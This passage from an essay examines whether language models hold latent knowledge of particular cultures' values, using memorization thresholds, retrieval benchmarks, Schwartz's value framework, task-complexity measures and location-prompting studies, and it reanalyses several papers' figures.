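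The knapsack account implies that a model can learn more facts when some are removed from its training data. Gu and colleagues trained a model with 410 million parameters on 1.28 million biographies at a ratio of 0.2, and it recalled 0.4% of the attributes. When they randomly removed half of the biographies but kept the ratio the same, each remaining one appeared twice as often and accuracy rose to 37%. When they kept 62.5% of the biographies, accuracy was only about 1%. With a fixed budget of text, a developer might therefore achieve more by covering 50 cultures well than by covering 100 thinly, but would have to choose which 50 to leave out.

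Rewriting the facts more compactly avoids that choice. In a test with real Wikipedia biographies, Gu and colleagues added one-line versions equal to 10% of the original text, and performance improved fourfold. Birth dates are easy to condense this way, but it is less clear how to reduce an elder's judgement to one line, although a proverb may come close.

### Whether the threshold applies to values

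The mixing ratio of 0.2 is so high because it was divided among biographies of 320,000 people. Each biography made up only about 6 parts in 10 million of the text, and learning began when that rose to roughly 1 part in a million. A culture therefore doesn't need to fill a fifth of the corpus before a model learns anything about it. Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the training text for OLMo 2, an open family of models, and models learn a great deal from it.

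Other experiments have found that much smaller amounts of text are enough when there is less to learn. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted four invented texts into the training data of a model with about 1 billion parameters, adjusting the amount along the way until the model had learned the facts. Teaching the model each text took about 0.003% of the training data, which is still some 6.5 million tokens, or dozens of books' worth of repetition.

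Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied the simple skill of saying which of two countries is larger. A model with 163 million parameters learned it when example sentences made up 0.1% of its training text, but not when they made up 0.01%. Those examples were worded exactly like the test, so learning the skill from ordinary prose would presumably take more examples.

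The most important reply to Gu and colleagues' result is that the threshold also falls as models grow. Their own theory predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model of size M stores a fact is proportional to 1/M^(α+1). They estimated from the web text that the exponent should be 1.283, and measured 1.152. At the measured rate, a model ten times larger can store facts about 14 times rarer.

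The threshold for the 70-million-parameter model was 1 part in a million. If the trend continued to 70 billion parameters, the threshold would fall about 2,900-fold, and a 100-token passage would need to appear about 35 times in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. This extrapolation is very rough, since the largest model that Gu and colleagues trained had 6.9 billion parameters, but it suggests that the requirement for a large modern model could be modest.

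Some evidence suggests that the trend continues in real models. Gu and colleagues tested three published families (Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2) on facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. They used page views to estimate how common each fact was in the training text. Within each family, the larger models generally answered reliably about less popular subjects. Huang and colleagues pretrained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on text that included new tasks, and only the larger ones learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. The largest models Calderon and colleagues tested had stored nearly all of the study's Wikipedia facts, including the obscure ones.

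The threshold is also not sharp in natural text. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts a model gained and lost between checkpoints. The model learned roughly 8% of the facts whose subject and answer had appeared together in only 1 to 10 passages since the last checkpoint, and it forgot roughly 5% of those whose subject and answer had appeared together more than a thousand times. Gu and colleagues expect sudden jumps to be less visible in real corpora, which mix easy and hard material, but they think an individual fact or procedure may still go unlearned if it is too rare.

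Critics of the comparison can also point out that values are correlated, unlike the attributes in random biographies. A model can't use Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace to guess her employer, so it has to store each attribute separately. The World Values Survey's cultural map places countries on two axes using ten questions, and a country's position helps predict its answers to many other questions. If a model divided each axis into 32 steps, it could record a people's position in 10 bits, a third of what it needs for four facts about one invented person.

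Models also have thresholds for learning patterns they can generalise. Gu and colleagues saw the same sudden jump when they taught models to calculate the slope between two points, which requires a rule rather than a list of facts. But models need few distinct examples to learn a rule. In a related test, a 70-million-parameter model learned to pick the largest of 30 numbers 60% of the time after seeing fewer than 3,500 different lists, although it saw them often and the dataset containing them made up half of its training text.

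Correlations between values also help a model recover only the values that a people shares with similar peoples. A model that has learned a general West African respect for kin could predict that an Igbo family consults its elders, but not that the harvest goes first to the extended family's branches and then to each household. The model has to store anything that departs from the regional pattern separately, as it would a person's birthplace.

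The small model in Chan and colleagues' experiment relied on shortcuts before it learned the right answer. Early in training, it tended to name whichever country it had seen more often, regardless of size, and later it favoured a position in the question, such as the country mentioned first. The OLMo 2 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, relied on similar shortcuts while learning from natural text alone. In that corpus, China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million. If a model falls back on whatever is common when it lacks an answer, that would help explain why it offers American advice to an Igbo family.

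### Borrowed food and clothing

An older study traced this kind of fallback in a model's answers about real cultures. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, chose OLMo-7B because its whole pretraining corpus is open to search. Their method, MEMOED, tests whether the model's answers about a culture reflect associations in that corpus. It has four steps:

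1. They gave the model unfinished sentences, such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", for 110 cultures. They collected 300 continuations per culture about food and 300 about clothing.
2. Another language model picked out the items mentioned, which came to 2,370 foods and 1,002 kinds of clothing.
3. They searched the corpus for documents that could have taught the model to link an item with a culture. A document usually counted if the two appeared close enough together for the model to read both at once, and if it mentioned that culture at least as often as all others combined.
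4. For each item, they calculated what share of its documents supported each culture. If one culture's share stood far above the rest, they classed the association as memorized.

By this test, 46% of the distinct foods and 26% of the distinct clothing items the model mentioned had a memorized association with some culture. But memorized items made up only about 4% of all its answers about food and 0.8% of those about clothing, counting repeats. Most of its answers were generic items such as chicken or jeans, which it gave for more than half of the cultures.

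Memorized items were also unevenly spread across cultures. Memorized foods made up 42% of the answers for Mexico and none of those for Trinidad. Of the 110 cultures, 97 had at least one memorized food, but only 45 had a memorized item of clothing. Cultures mentioned in more documents tended to have more memorized items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Cultures with fewer documents about food were more likely to be given dishes the model had memorized for other cultures. The model also borrowed clothing across cultures, for example by describing South Koreans as wearing kimonos.

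Li and colleagues conclude that pretraining gave the model too little material on rare cultures to memorize. The correlations fit that explanation, but the method can't distinguish between items the model never stored and items it stored but didn't produce. A Trinidadian dish missing from 300 continuations could be either, especially since the prompts gave only a nationality as a cue. The fourth step also exaggerates the borrowing because it tends to assign an item to the culture that stands out most. It assigns biryani to India, so biryani counts as borrowed in a Pakistani context, although Pakistanis eat plenty of it. The study also covers food and clothing rather than values.

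### Supplying knowledge when the model answers

Training a model on more text may not supply what it lacks on the subjects that need it most. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that models given further pretraining on new documents learned little about entities that were rare in their original data. *Retrieval* avoids this problem by leaving the model unchanged. A search system adds relevant documents to the prompt, so the model only has to read and use them.

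Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MSQA*, tried this on questions that native speakers had written from local sources. The benchmark has 1,064 questions in 11 languages on topics such as customs, beliefs and local history, each with one short factual answer. Without retrieval, the best of 21 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 68% correctly, and the second best, GPT-5.5, answered 55%.

Web search raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Lite by only 4 to 5 percentage points and left DeepSeek V3.2 unchanged at 18.5%. Chen and colleagues say this is because search engines index many local sources poorly and models sometimes misapply the documents they do receive. English sources could not have replaced the local ones, since a separate check found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 questions in other languages.

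In a further comparison, the models scored 21.1 when they answered in the original language without retrieval. Retrieval raised the score to 25.9, translating the question into English without retrieval raised it to 25.5, and doing both gave 25.8. Translation adds no facts about the culture, so the models probably already had some of the missing answers and English was a better cue for them. In every condition, the models still missed about three-quarters of the answers.

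Chen and colleagues also found signs that local pretraining data make a difference. On the French questions, CroissantLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model built with French in mind, scored 13.1, while a general multilingual model of the same size scored 3.6. The two models differ in other ways, so the gap may not be due to the French data alone. French is one of the best-documented languages, and the benchmark includes no African language. A developer repeating this for Igbo would first need enough Igbo text to train on, and one using retrieval would need a written account of how families share a harvest.

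## The case that only a culture's weighting of familiar values is missing

A model may have learned what loyalty, piety and autonomy are and lack only one community's ranking of them. Novels, scripture and advice columns from many countries could have taught it what families owe their elders, but not that an Igbo family puts the lineage's claim on the harvest above an individual's. If so, a few sentences from someone who knows the community might be enough, because the model could infer the rest from what it has learned about families in general. The developer would not need thousands of Igbo documents or an Igbo ranking already hidden in the model.

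In a well-known parallel from psychology, Schwartz argues in *Basic Human Values* that people in all cultures recognise the same ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. People rank the ten differently, but samples from 67 nations suggest that the same values conflict everywhere, such as self-direction and conformity. Researchers in 18 countries added survey items about locally important values that they thought might be missing from the list. The new items correlated with the existing values as expected and revealed no eleventh value.

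If a model lacked just a culture's ranking of these ten values, it would be missing only about 22 bits of information, because ten values have 3,628,800 possible orders and log₂ 3,628,800 ≈ 22.

This view is implicit in methods that steer models along shared value dimensions. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) used 5% of the data from an American opinion survey to build value profiles for 22 demographic groups. Models generally predicted a group's most common answers better when the prompt included the group's profile than when it only named the group. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models along the two axes of the World Values Survey's cultural map, although moving a model along one axis often shifted it along the other.

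A short description can carry a lot of information about one person. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had one language model read a sample of someone's ratings, such as ratings of opinions or hateful posts, and describe the person's values in plain English. A second model used the description to predict that person's ratings of other items. On the four largest datasets, the descriptions preserved over 70% of the predictive information in the sample ratings. But the descriptions were of individuals, and the largest dataset was American, so the second model may have needed little extra information to interpret them.

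### What a ranking leaves out

Some concepts have no obvious place on a shared scale. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) maps twelve Chinese Social Values onto Schwartz's framework and finds no direct counterpart for Prosperity, defined as national economic and military strength. *Cross-cultural value alignment frameworks for responsible AI governance* (2025) warns that frameworks like Schwartz's may underrepresent the Confucian idea of *ren* (humaneness) and the African idea of *ubuntu* (roughly, that people are people through other people).

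Schwartz's results from 18 countries are only a partial answer. People who prize ubuntu may also score high on benevolence, but a model given only their benevolence scores could not infer what ubuntu requires of them. Schwartz accepts that no test can settle whether his list of ten values is complete.

A ranking also omits the rules for when and to whom a value applies. The anthropologist Alan Fiske, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Models Theory* summarises, thinks that people everywhere organise their relationships using four basic models: sharing within a group, ranking by authority, keeping an even balance, and using ratios such as prices. Each culture adds rules of five kinds, which settle:

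- which parts of life a model governs;
- which people it relates;
- what counts as an equal share, an honour and so on;
- how people signal the relationship;
- how much the culture favours one model over another.

Only the last of these is a weighting. The harvest dispute may depend on the second. If one branch of the family has 4 members and the other has 12, the smaller branch would get a quarter of the harvest under equal portions for individuals and half under equal portions for branches. Both methods keep an even balance, so instructing a model to give equality less weight and family more would not specify which one to use.

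Even the ranking seems to depend on the situation. Schwartz says that a value influences action when it is both relevant in the context and important to the person. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, tested how well a person's general ranking predicts their ranking in specific cases. More than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in Schwartz's questionnaire, then ranked the values that should guide the answers to specific questions about family, work and other topics. The questionnaire correctly predicted which of two values a person would rank higher about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On average, conformity outweighed self-direction in questions about law and justice, but self-direction was weighted about three times as heavily in questions about personal life choices.

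The test was hard because the researchers deliberately chose questions with several defensible answers and relied on a language model to translate people's stated priorities into Schwartz's ten values. A community's average may also be more stable than one person's questionnaire. Yao and colleagues found that priorities were most alike among people of the same culture answering questions on the same topic, so a developer could supply a separate ranking for each topic. Rankings for the study's 15 broad topics would take up about 327 bits, or 41 bytes, which is still very small, but someone would have to know all 15.

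Stating a rule may work better than stating a value. In *The Culture Within*, models wrote their own advice for everyday situations, and two other models checked it against documented local norms. These are the shares of advice that fitted the norm, across the three models tested:

| What the prompt stated | Advice that fitted the local norm |
|---|---|
| The relevant value | 61% to 75% |
| The value and the country | 76% to 89% |
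| The norm and the country | 93% to 96% |
| A false norm and the country | 16% to 43% |

The rows that include a value cover only the situations for which the benchmark had one. A value identifies what matters but not what to do about it. Even these prompts gave more help than a general ranking of values would, because each named the value relevant to the situation. The last row shows that the models usually followed a stated norm whether or not it was true, so a mistaken outside description of Igbo inheritance could make their advice worse than no description.

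### Measuring how much a model needs

Tomás Vergara-Browne and colleagues offer a way to measure what a developer must add, in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. A task T, in their terms, is a set of inputs with a way to score the outputs. Its complexity, C(T), is the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a chosen score. C(T | model) is the length of the shortest program that reaches the same score when it can also use the model, whose own size does not count. The information that the model holds about the task is the difference:

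I(T; model) = C(T) − C(T | model)

Without a language model, a program that solved most school maths problems written in English would have to be very long, because it would need to handle English as well as arithmetic. If the program can use a good model, a short one may be enough, in which case the model holds most of the information needed to solve the problems.

Nobody can compute these shortest lengths exactly. A researcher who finds a working program knows only that the shortest one is no longer than that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore searched for short programs of three kinds:

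- *Data* programs contain compressed training examples and train the model on them before it answers.
- *Parameter* programs contain a small set of extra weights to attach to the model.
- *Prompt* programs contain compressed instructions or sample answers.

Prompts achieved modest gains with the shortest programs, training examples worked best at medium lengths, and extra weights needed the longest programs.

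The pretrained models solved between 3% and 30% of the maths problems unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72%. A program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, raised it to 78%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

Extra weights can take up far less space than they did in these experiments. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, brought a model with 8 billion parameters to 91% on the same maths test by training only 13 numbers, which occupy 26 bytes. (This figure leaves out the code that runs the model, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues count.)

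Post-training makes the necessary programs even shorter. The pretrained version of Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best maths score. After post-training, making the program longer than about 1.25 kilobytes barely raised the score. This may be partly because the post-training data included practice problems for the same test.

Post-training could have the opposite effect on a value that raters dislike. In the earlier example, where training cut the chance of an Igbo answer from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 890,000, a program would need about 20 bits instead of 7 to specify that answer. The 13 extra bits add little difficulty if the developer knows which answer to specify.

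### Why matching a survey proves little

A short program is impressive only if the task would be hard without the model. Survey answers don't meet this condition. Suppose a developer wants to reproduce a country's most common answers to 200 questions with ten options each. Specifying one option out of ten takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so all 200 answers take about 664 bits, or 83 bytes.

The full distributions take more space. Each question needs only nine percentages, because the tenth is whatever remains. A whole number from 0 to 100 fits in 7 bits, so the total for 200 questions is 200 × 9 × 7 = 12,600 bits, or about 1.6 kilobytes.

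| What the developer stores | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| One ranking of ten values | 3 bytes |
| A separate ranking for each of 15 topics | 41 bytes |
| The most common answers to 200 questions | 83 bytes |
| The full distributions for 200 questions | 1.6 kilobytes |

A list can therefore reproduce the survey profile without a language model. In the notation above, C(T) for the most common answers is at most 83 bytes plus the length of a short script to print them, so a model can save the developer very little. A few hundred training examples could easily contain the whole profile, so a model that matches Nigeria's survey answers after training on those examples may have memorised the list.

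The maths result is different because the test problems were not in the program. Nobody can list the answers to every possible maths problem, and a 545-byte program is too small to teach maths, so the model must have supplied most of what it needed to solve the test problems.

### Testing what the developer did not supply

The informative test is how a model behaves on questions and situations that neither its prompt nor its new training data covered. Before any training, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* points out, a latent ability and an absent one can look identical. That paper proposes a measure that depends on held-out performance. For n training answers,

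EDL is the total number of bits needed to predict the n answers, each just before the model trains on it, minus n times the average number of bits per held-out answer after training.

Excess description length (EDL) measures how much information the model absorbed that also helps with new questions. If the 200 survey answers follow no pattern, the model needs 3.32 bits for each answer when it first sees it, and still needs 3.32 bits for each new answer afterwards. The EDL is therefore zero, even if the model has memorised all 200.

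Now suppose that 20 answers are enough to fit the model to the community's outlook, and that each later answer takes only 1 bit to encode. The 200 training answers then take 20 × 3.32 + 180 × 1 ≈ 246 bits, and 200 new answers would take 200 bits, so the EDL is about 46 bits. Those 46 bits shorten the encoding of every new answer by more than 2 bits. Such a large improvement from so little information suggests that the model already had most of the relevant structure.

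That structure is not necessarily knowledge of this particular community. Because values are correlated, a simple statistical model could also predict some of the missing answers. A fair test would compare the language model's predictions with those of such a model, or with a neighbouring people's answers. It could also leave out more data. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) tests models on values absent from their training, countries absent from it, and both together. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) leaves out questions but trains on people from all 12 of its countries, so it is a weaker test of what a model knows about an unfamiliar country.

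It is harder to carry a trained change in a value's weight over to new situations than to new survey questions. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to give one of Schwartz's values the lowest rating in a survey while keeping their ratings of the other values the same. The training also lowered the models' ratings of held-out statements about that value. The researchers then asked the models to judge real quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They scored how far each model's judgements moved towards those of someone who cares less about the value, with positive scores for movement in that direction.

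The average scores were 5, 11 and 19 for the three models, so the survey training carried over somewhat. But scores varied greatly by value. Security scored 61 in one model, while conformity scored slightly below zero in all three, even though the models' survey ratings of conformity had fallen. That failure matters for cultures that put more weight on fitting in than American advice does. Nie and colleagues found that training statements about taking action transferred more reliably than statements about restraint or deference.

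Test situations also have to distinguish between values that can lead to the same answer. Yao and colleagues describe a participant from Singapore and one from China who both wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation. The first cared about accuracy and the second about public safety and social order. A question about a true report that might cause panic could separate these values. In the harvest dispute, a family with equal-sized branches would be a poor test, because dividing by branch or by person would give each branch the same amount.

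### Who recognises the right answer

Selection also requires information from outside the model. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 settlements of the harvest dispute and an elder picks the one that fits. The choice conveys only log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, but those bits have to come from someone who can tell a good settlement from a plausible bad one. Task complexity leaves this out because it counts the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. Morris and colleagues, for example, trained their 13 numbers by reinforcement learning, which needs a reward for good answers, and maths problems come with an answer key that can provide one. Training on worked examples required updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform equally well.

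People's judgement is the closest thing to an answer key for values, but ordinary ratings record it poorly. Yao and colleagues examined why people preferred one chatbot response to another in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 56% mentioned helpfulness. An elder who picks the better of two responses might be rewarding clear writing, so a developer would do better to ask the elder which claims should come first and why.

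A model cannot easily replace the elder. When Yao and colleagues had models play members of the four Asian cultures, the simulated answers varied less than real people's. They also tended to be closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what they themselves believed.

Researchers who ask real people must still choose whom to ask. On Schwartz's questionnaire, the average difference between demographic groups within a culture was 0.31, compared with 0.35 between cultures. If Igbo communities vary as much, a ranking of values taken only from elders could misrepresent younger Igbo almost as badly as a ranking borrowed from another people.

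## What prompts and examples recover

The simplest way to look for latent values is to name a place in the prompt and see what changes. The name alone does not describe how people there live, so any change draws on what the model has already learned. Sample survey answers supply some information about those values, but the model still has to infer what they imply for other questions.

### Naming the user's location

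*DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) tested location prompts with 304 questions about food, family and leisure. The questions come from BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday life in different cultures, with the country names removed. Each question offers four answers, each correct for a different one of 12 cultures, and the models were not shown which place each answer came from. For "What do people usually have for breakfast?", one set of options is eggs (United States), porridge (West Java), soy milk (China) and toast (United Kingdom).

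Six models answered under four conditions:

1. No context.
2. A line giving the user's location, such as West Java.
3. The location, plus a line saying that the user wants a familiar and locally appropriate choice.
4. No location, but a one-line fact about each option, such as that porridge is a common breakfast in West Java.

In the second and third conditions, the researchers asked each question four times, so that the user came from each option's culture once.

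With no context, British options received a share of 0.182 of the models' choices and American options 0.170. An equal split would have given each culture 0.083. Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria received 0.030 each. (These shares adjust for how often each culture's option was on offer.)

The location made a clear difference. Every model picked the requested culture's option much more often than the 25% expected from random guessing. The table also gives the researchers' measure of inequality, the gap between the four cultures the models chose most by default (the UK, the US, China and South Korea) and the three they chose least (Ethiopia, Northern Nigeria and Assam, in north-eastern India).

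| Model | Complied, location only | Complied, location and instruction | Gap by default | Gap with location and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 56.7% | 66.1% | 0.122 | 0.176 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.8% | 66.1% | 0.122 | 0.159 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.6% | 63.7% | 0.110 | 0.180 |
| Qwen3 8B | 48.6% | 58.0% | 0.111 | 0.152 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 46.7% | 55.9% | 0.104 | 0.189 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 42.5% | 49.6% | 0.097 | 0.151 |

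The reported gap widened in all six models. Arora, Saraogi and colleagues conclude that prompts mainly benefit cultures that are already well represented, and that only changes to training or retrieval can fix this.

However, the two gap columns appear to use different scales. The default gap compares shares of all choices, which are spread over 12 cultures. The gap after prompting looks like a difference in compliance, where the models choose among four options. When given the location and the instruction, the models complied 48% of the time for the three least-chosen cultures and 64% for the other nine. That 16-point difference is close to the last column's average of 17.

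Each culture's option appeared in about a third of the questions, so tripling a culture's default share gives roughly how often the models chose its option when it was available. By this estimate, the models by default chose the four favoured cultures' options about 41% of the time and the three neglected cultures' options about 11% of the time. The strongest prompt reduced this gap from about 30 percentage points to about 17.

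The same mismatch affects the researchers' measure of how much a location helped each culture. They report a lift of 0.25 to 0.41 for the three neglected cultures, depending on the model, and 0.44 to 0.58 for the UK. (Their summary calls the gains for underrepresented cultures "near-zero", which their own figures contradict.) On a common scale, the approximate results are:

| Culture | Chosen by default when on offer | Chosen when the prompt named the location |
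|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 55% | 62% to 76% |
| Assam | 14% | 32% to 46% |
| Ethiopia | 9% | 31% to 44% |
| Northern Nigeria | 9% | 28% to 40% |

Naming the place raised the neglected cultures' scores by about 25 points, close to the average gain for all 12, but they still had the lowest scores afterward.

This is still weaker evidence of stored knowledge than it looks. A model that knew nothing about Northern Nigeria could reach 25% by dropping its preference for British and American answers and guessing. It could do better by ruling out options it associated with other places. Only the part of the 28% to 40% above what such a model could score suggests that the models know what people in Northern Nigeria do. With the added instruction, they chose the Northern Nigerian option 41% of the time, the Ethiopian one 49% and the Assamese one 55%. They probably know something about all three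 places, and least about Northern Nigeria.

The measure is also noisy. Many British people eat porridge for breakfast, but a model that chose it for a British user would have been marked wrong on the question above.

In the fourth condition, the facts hardly changed the models' choices. Northern Nigeria's share rose from 0.030 to 0.033 and Ethiopia's from 0.030 to 0.045. The researchers take this as evidence that the bias is deeply entrenched in the models' weights. But learning that porridge is common in West Java gives a model no reason to prefer porridge when the question doesn't mention West Java. A better test would give the model both the facts and the user's location.

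Arora, Saraogi and colleagues attribute the pattern to unbalanced training data but did not examine any training data. They also sorted cultures into "high-resource" and "low-resource" groups by how often the models chose them, not by how much text exists about them. The questions mostly concern habits, and a model could learn what Northern Nigerians eat for breakfast without learning how they weigh a brother's claim against a son's. It would not learn much about the Igbo in the south from either.

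### Predicting a country's survey answers

Questions from the World Values Survey measure values more directly. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four larger models 101 of these questions. They tested 13 combinations of language and country: Egypt, Jordan and Morocco in Arabic; Britain, Kenya and the United States in English; Argentina, Colombia and Mexico in Spanish; Canada in French; and India, Russia and China in their main languages.

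They compared four prompts. One only translated the question. The others added "I am from Kenya", "Answer as if you are from Kenya" or "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?", with the appropriate country and language. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought a model's answers to the population's, compared with its answers to the plain English question. Negative numbers mean the answers moved further away.

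| Model | Language only | User's country | Role play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The starting distance was between 0.31 and 0.37, so the best prompt reduced it by about a fifth for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but only 6% for Claude. These reductions understate how well the models represent the population's values, because the researchers compared a single answer with a whole population's distribution, and no prompt could have brought that distance to zero. In the invented survey question about consulting the extended family, for example, even the best single answer, "very", is 0.20 away from the population's distribution.

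The improvement was greatest where a country differs from the English-speaking world in well-known ways. All four models improved most clearly on questions about religion, such as how important God is in one's life. Jordan, Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia were among the countries with the largest gains, while Britain, Canada and the United States had the smallest. This is partly because a model that already answers like an American has little room to improve on the United States.

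Finer distinctions were harder to predict. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' trust in institutions and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported. It also predicted that Argentines and Colombians would be more optimistic than average about science, but they are less optimistic. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that the models retrieve a coarse cultural schema that gets the direction of the most visible differences right. Such a schema would leave out details like an Igbo rule for dividing a harvest.

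The type of prompt matters as much as the country. A prediction is a factual claim about other people, so a model can predict that most Jordanians consider God very important just as it can state Jordan's population. It may have been trained on summaries of the survey. Advising a Jordanian in line with those priorities is a further step. Prompts like "I am from Jordan", which are closer to what a real user would write, had much less effect on GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen. Jeripity Venkata's advice study found a similarly modest shift when users said they were from Nigeria. Some of the knowledge that these three models seem to lack is therefore present, but they use it when asked for a prediction and not when told where the user is from.

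Someone who says where they are from has not asked for their neighbours' opinions. Whether a model should adapt its answers to those opinions is a separate question from whether it can, and Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on it.

Kenya is the only sub-Saharan country in the study, and the Kenyan target came from people interviewed in English. Like most survey-based work, the study therefore provides little evidence about the least documented peoples.

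### Adding sample answers

A prompt can also include a few of a population's actual answers. Choenni and Shutova tried this in 2024 (*Self-Alignment*, 2025) with five models that are now old, including Llama 3 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used the fill-in-the-gap sentences that Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein had made from the World Values Survey, such as "Religion is ___ to me". Before each test sentence, they placed five others, each completed with the answer most people in the country had given.

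They first asked each question ten times without examples and excluded those where every answer matched the country's majority. When Llama 3 was tested in English against American answers, at least one of its answers differed from the majority on 117 of 237 questions. The five examples improved its answers to 73% of those questions and worsened them on 18%. Across all models and languages, the examples improved answers to between 49% and 76% of the remaining questions and worsened them on between 5% and 39%.

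These percentages somewhat overstate the method's benefit. A question counted as imperfect if even one answer in ten was wrong, and a model that had been wrong every time could only stay the same or improve, so any change to the prompt would have raised some scores. But examples that shared words with the test question worked better than random ones, so the models were using the examples' content.

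It is less clear how the models used this information. In one prompt, the examples expressed no confidence in the press, the banks or parliament, and complete confidence in the courts and the police. Llama 3 then answered that the speaker had no confidence in the government, with the explanation that the speaker seemed to distrust one group of institutions and trust another. That inference is sensible for anyone with those opinions and requires no knowledge of a particular country. In rarer cases, the model's stated reason for agreeing was that the previous answers agreed.

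Five examples are also fewer than the 14 needed in the earlier Bayesian estimate for a culture with a starting probability of 1 in 1,000. Five could be enough because the examples were often closely related to the test question, which makes each one more informative. A fairer test of latent cultural knowledge would use examples on unrelated subjects and compare a country's own answers with a neighbour's. If five Pakistani answers about trust helped a model predict Pakistani views on marriage more than five Indian answers did, the model would probably have learned something about how Pakistani values are related.

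Choenni and Shutova used the same languages as Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, plus English, so their study also leaves out the least documented cultures. They treated each country's majority answer as the target, so a model could score perfectly while ignoring the views of a 49% minority.

*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) asks a model to score several possible responses on values such as care, loyalty and authority, rather than to answer as a certain kind of person. Five similar cases that people have already rated show the model how to score. A formula then picks the response whose scores are closest to a target profile. This worked better than describing the profile in the prompt and letting the model choose.

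Applied to the harvest, the target might be 0.9 for loyalty to kin and 0.4 for equal treatment. If the model scores one settlement at 0.8 and 0.5 and another at 0.2 and 0.9, their distances from the target are

√(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14 and √(0.7² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.86,

so the formula picks the first. The model has to recognise what each settlement expresses but does not need to know how the Igbo rank the two values. This suits the view that only a culture's weighting is missing. It also depends on the ratings, because people who have never seen an Igbo land dispute might misjudge which settlement shows more loyalty. Adams and colleagues took their examples from questions on an English-language Reddit forum, so their results do not show how well the method would work for such a case.

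### Asking in the local language

If a model learned about Telugu customs from Telugu text, asking in Telugu might elicit knowledge that asking in English does not. But models understand Telugu less well than English, which could hide the benefit. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate the two effects across about 80 models and 13 languages.

They asked two kinds of multiple-choice questions in both English and the local language. General questions needed no local knowledge, while cultural questions did. Raw scores on the two sets are hard to compare because one set may be more difficult, so the researchers used a standard model from educational testing:

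P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

Here b is the difficulty of the question and θ is the model's ability with that kind of question in that language. They then calculated

- general gap = θ(general, local language) − θ(general, English);
- cultural gap = θ(cultural, local language) − θ(cultural, English);
- access advantage = cultural gap − general gap.

The general gap measures how much worse the model is at the language. Subtracting it from the cultural gap should leave the effect of language on access to local knowledge.

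| Languages, from fewest to most resources | General gap | Cultural gap | Access advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

With the gaps in the first row, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly in English would answer 54% of equally difficult general questions correctly in Telugu or Nepali, but 75% of cultural ones. It would still do better in English on cultural questions, though by much less than its weak grasp of the local language would suggest. The access advantage was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language that the researchers plotted. The strongest commercial models, which had the smallest language penalty, usually answered cultural questions more accurately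 in the local language than in English.

Zhang and colleagues infer that models often hold local knowledge that their weak command of the language conceals. Translation could also explain the result. The general questions came from a translated benchmark, whereas the cultural questions came from local sources and were translated into English by a language model. Suppose that weak language skills lower a model's score by p and that translating a question lowers it by t. The local-language score minus the English score is then −p − t for general questions, where the local version is the translation, and −p + t for cultural questions, where the English version is. The cultural gap minus the general gap is 2t, which is positive even if the local language gives no special access to knowledge.

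To explain the whole effect, translation would have to reduce the odds of a correct answer by roughly 30% to 40%. That is a large reduction, given that native speakers checked the English versions and rejected poor ones. Translation therefore probably accounts for only part of the advantage, but the true advantage is likely to be smaller than the table shows.

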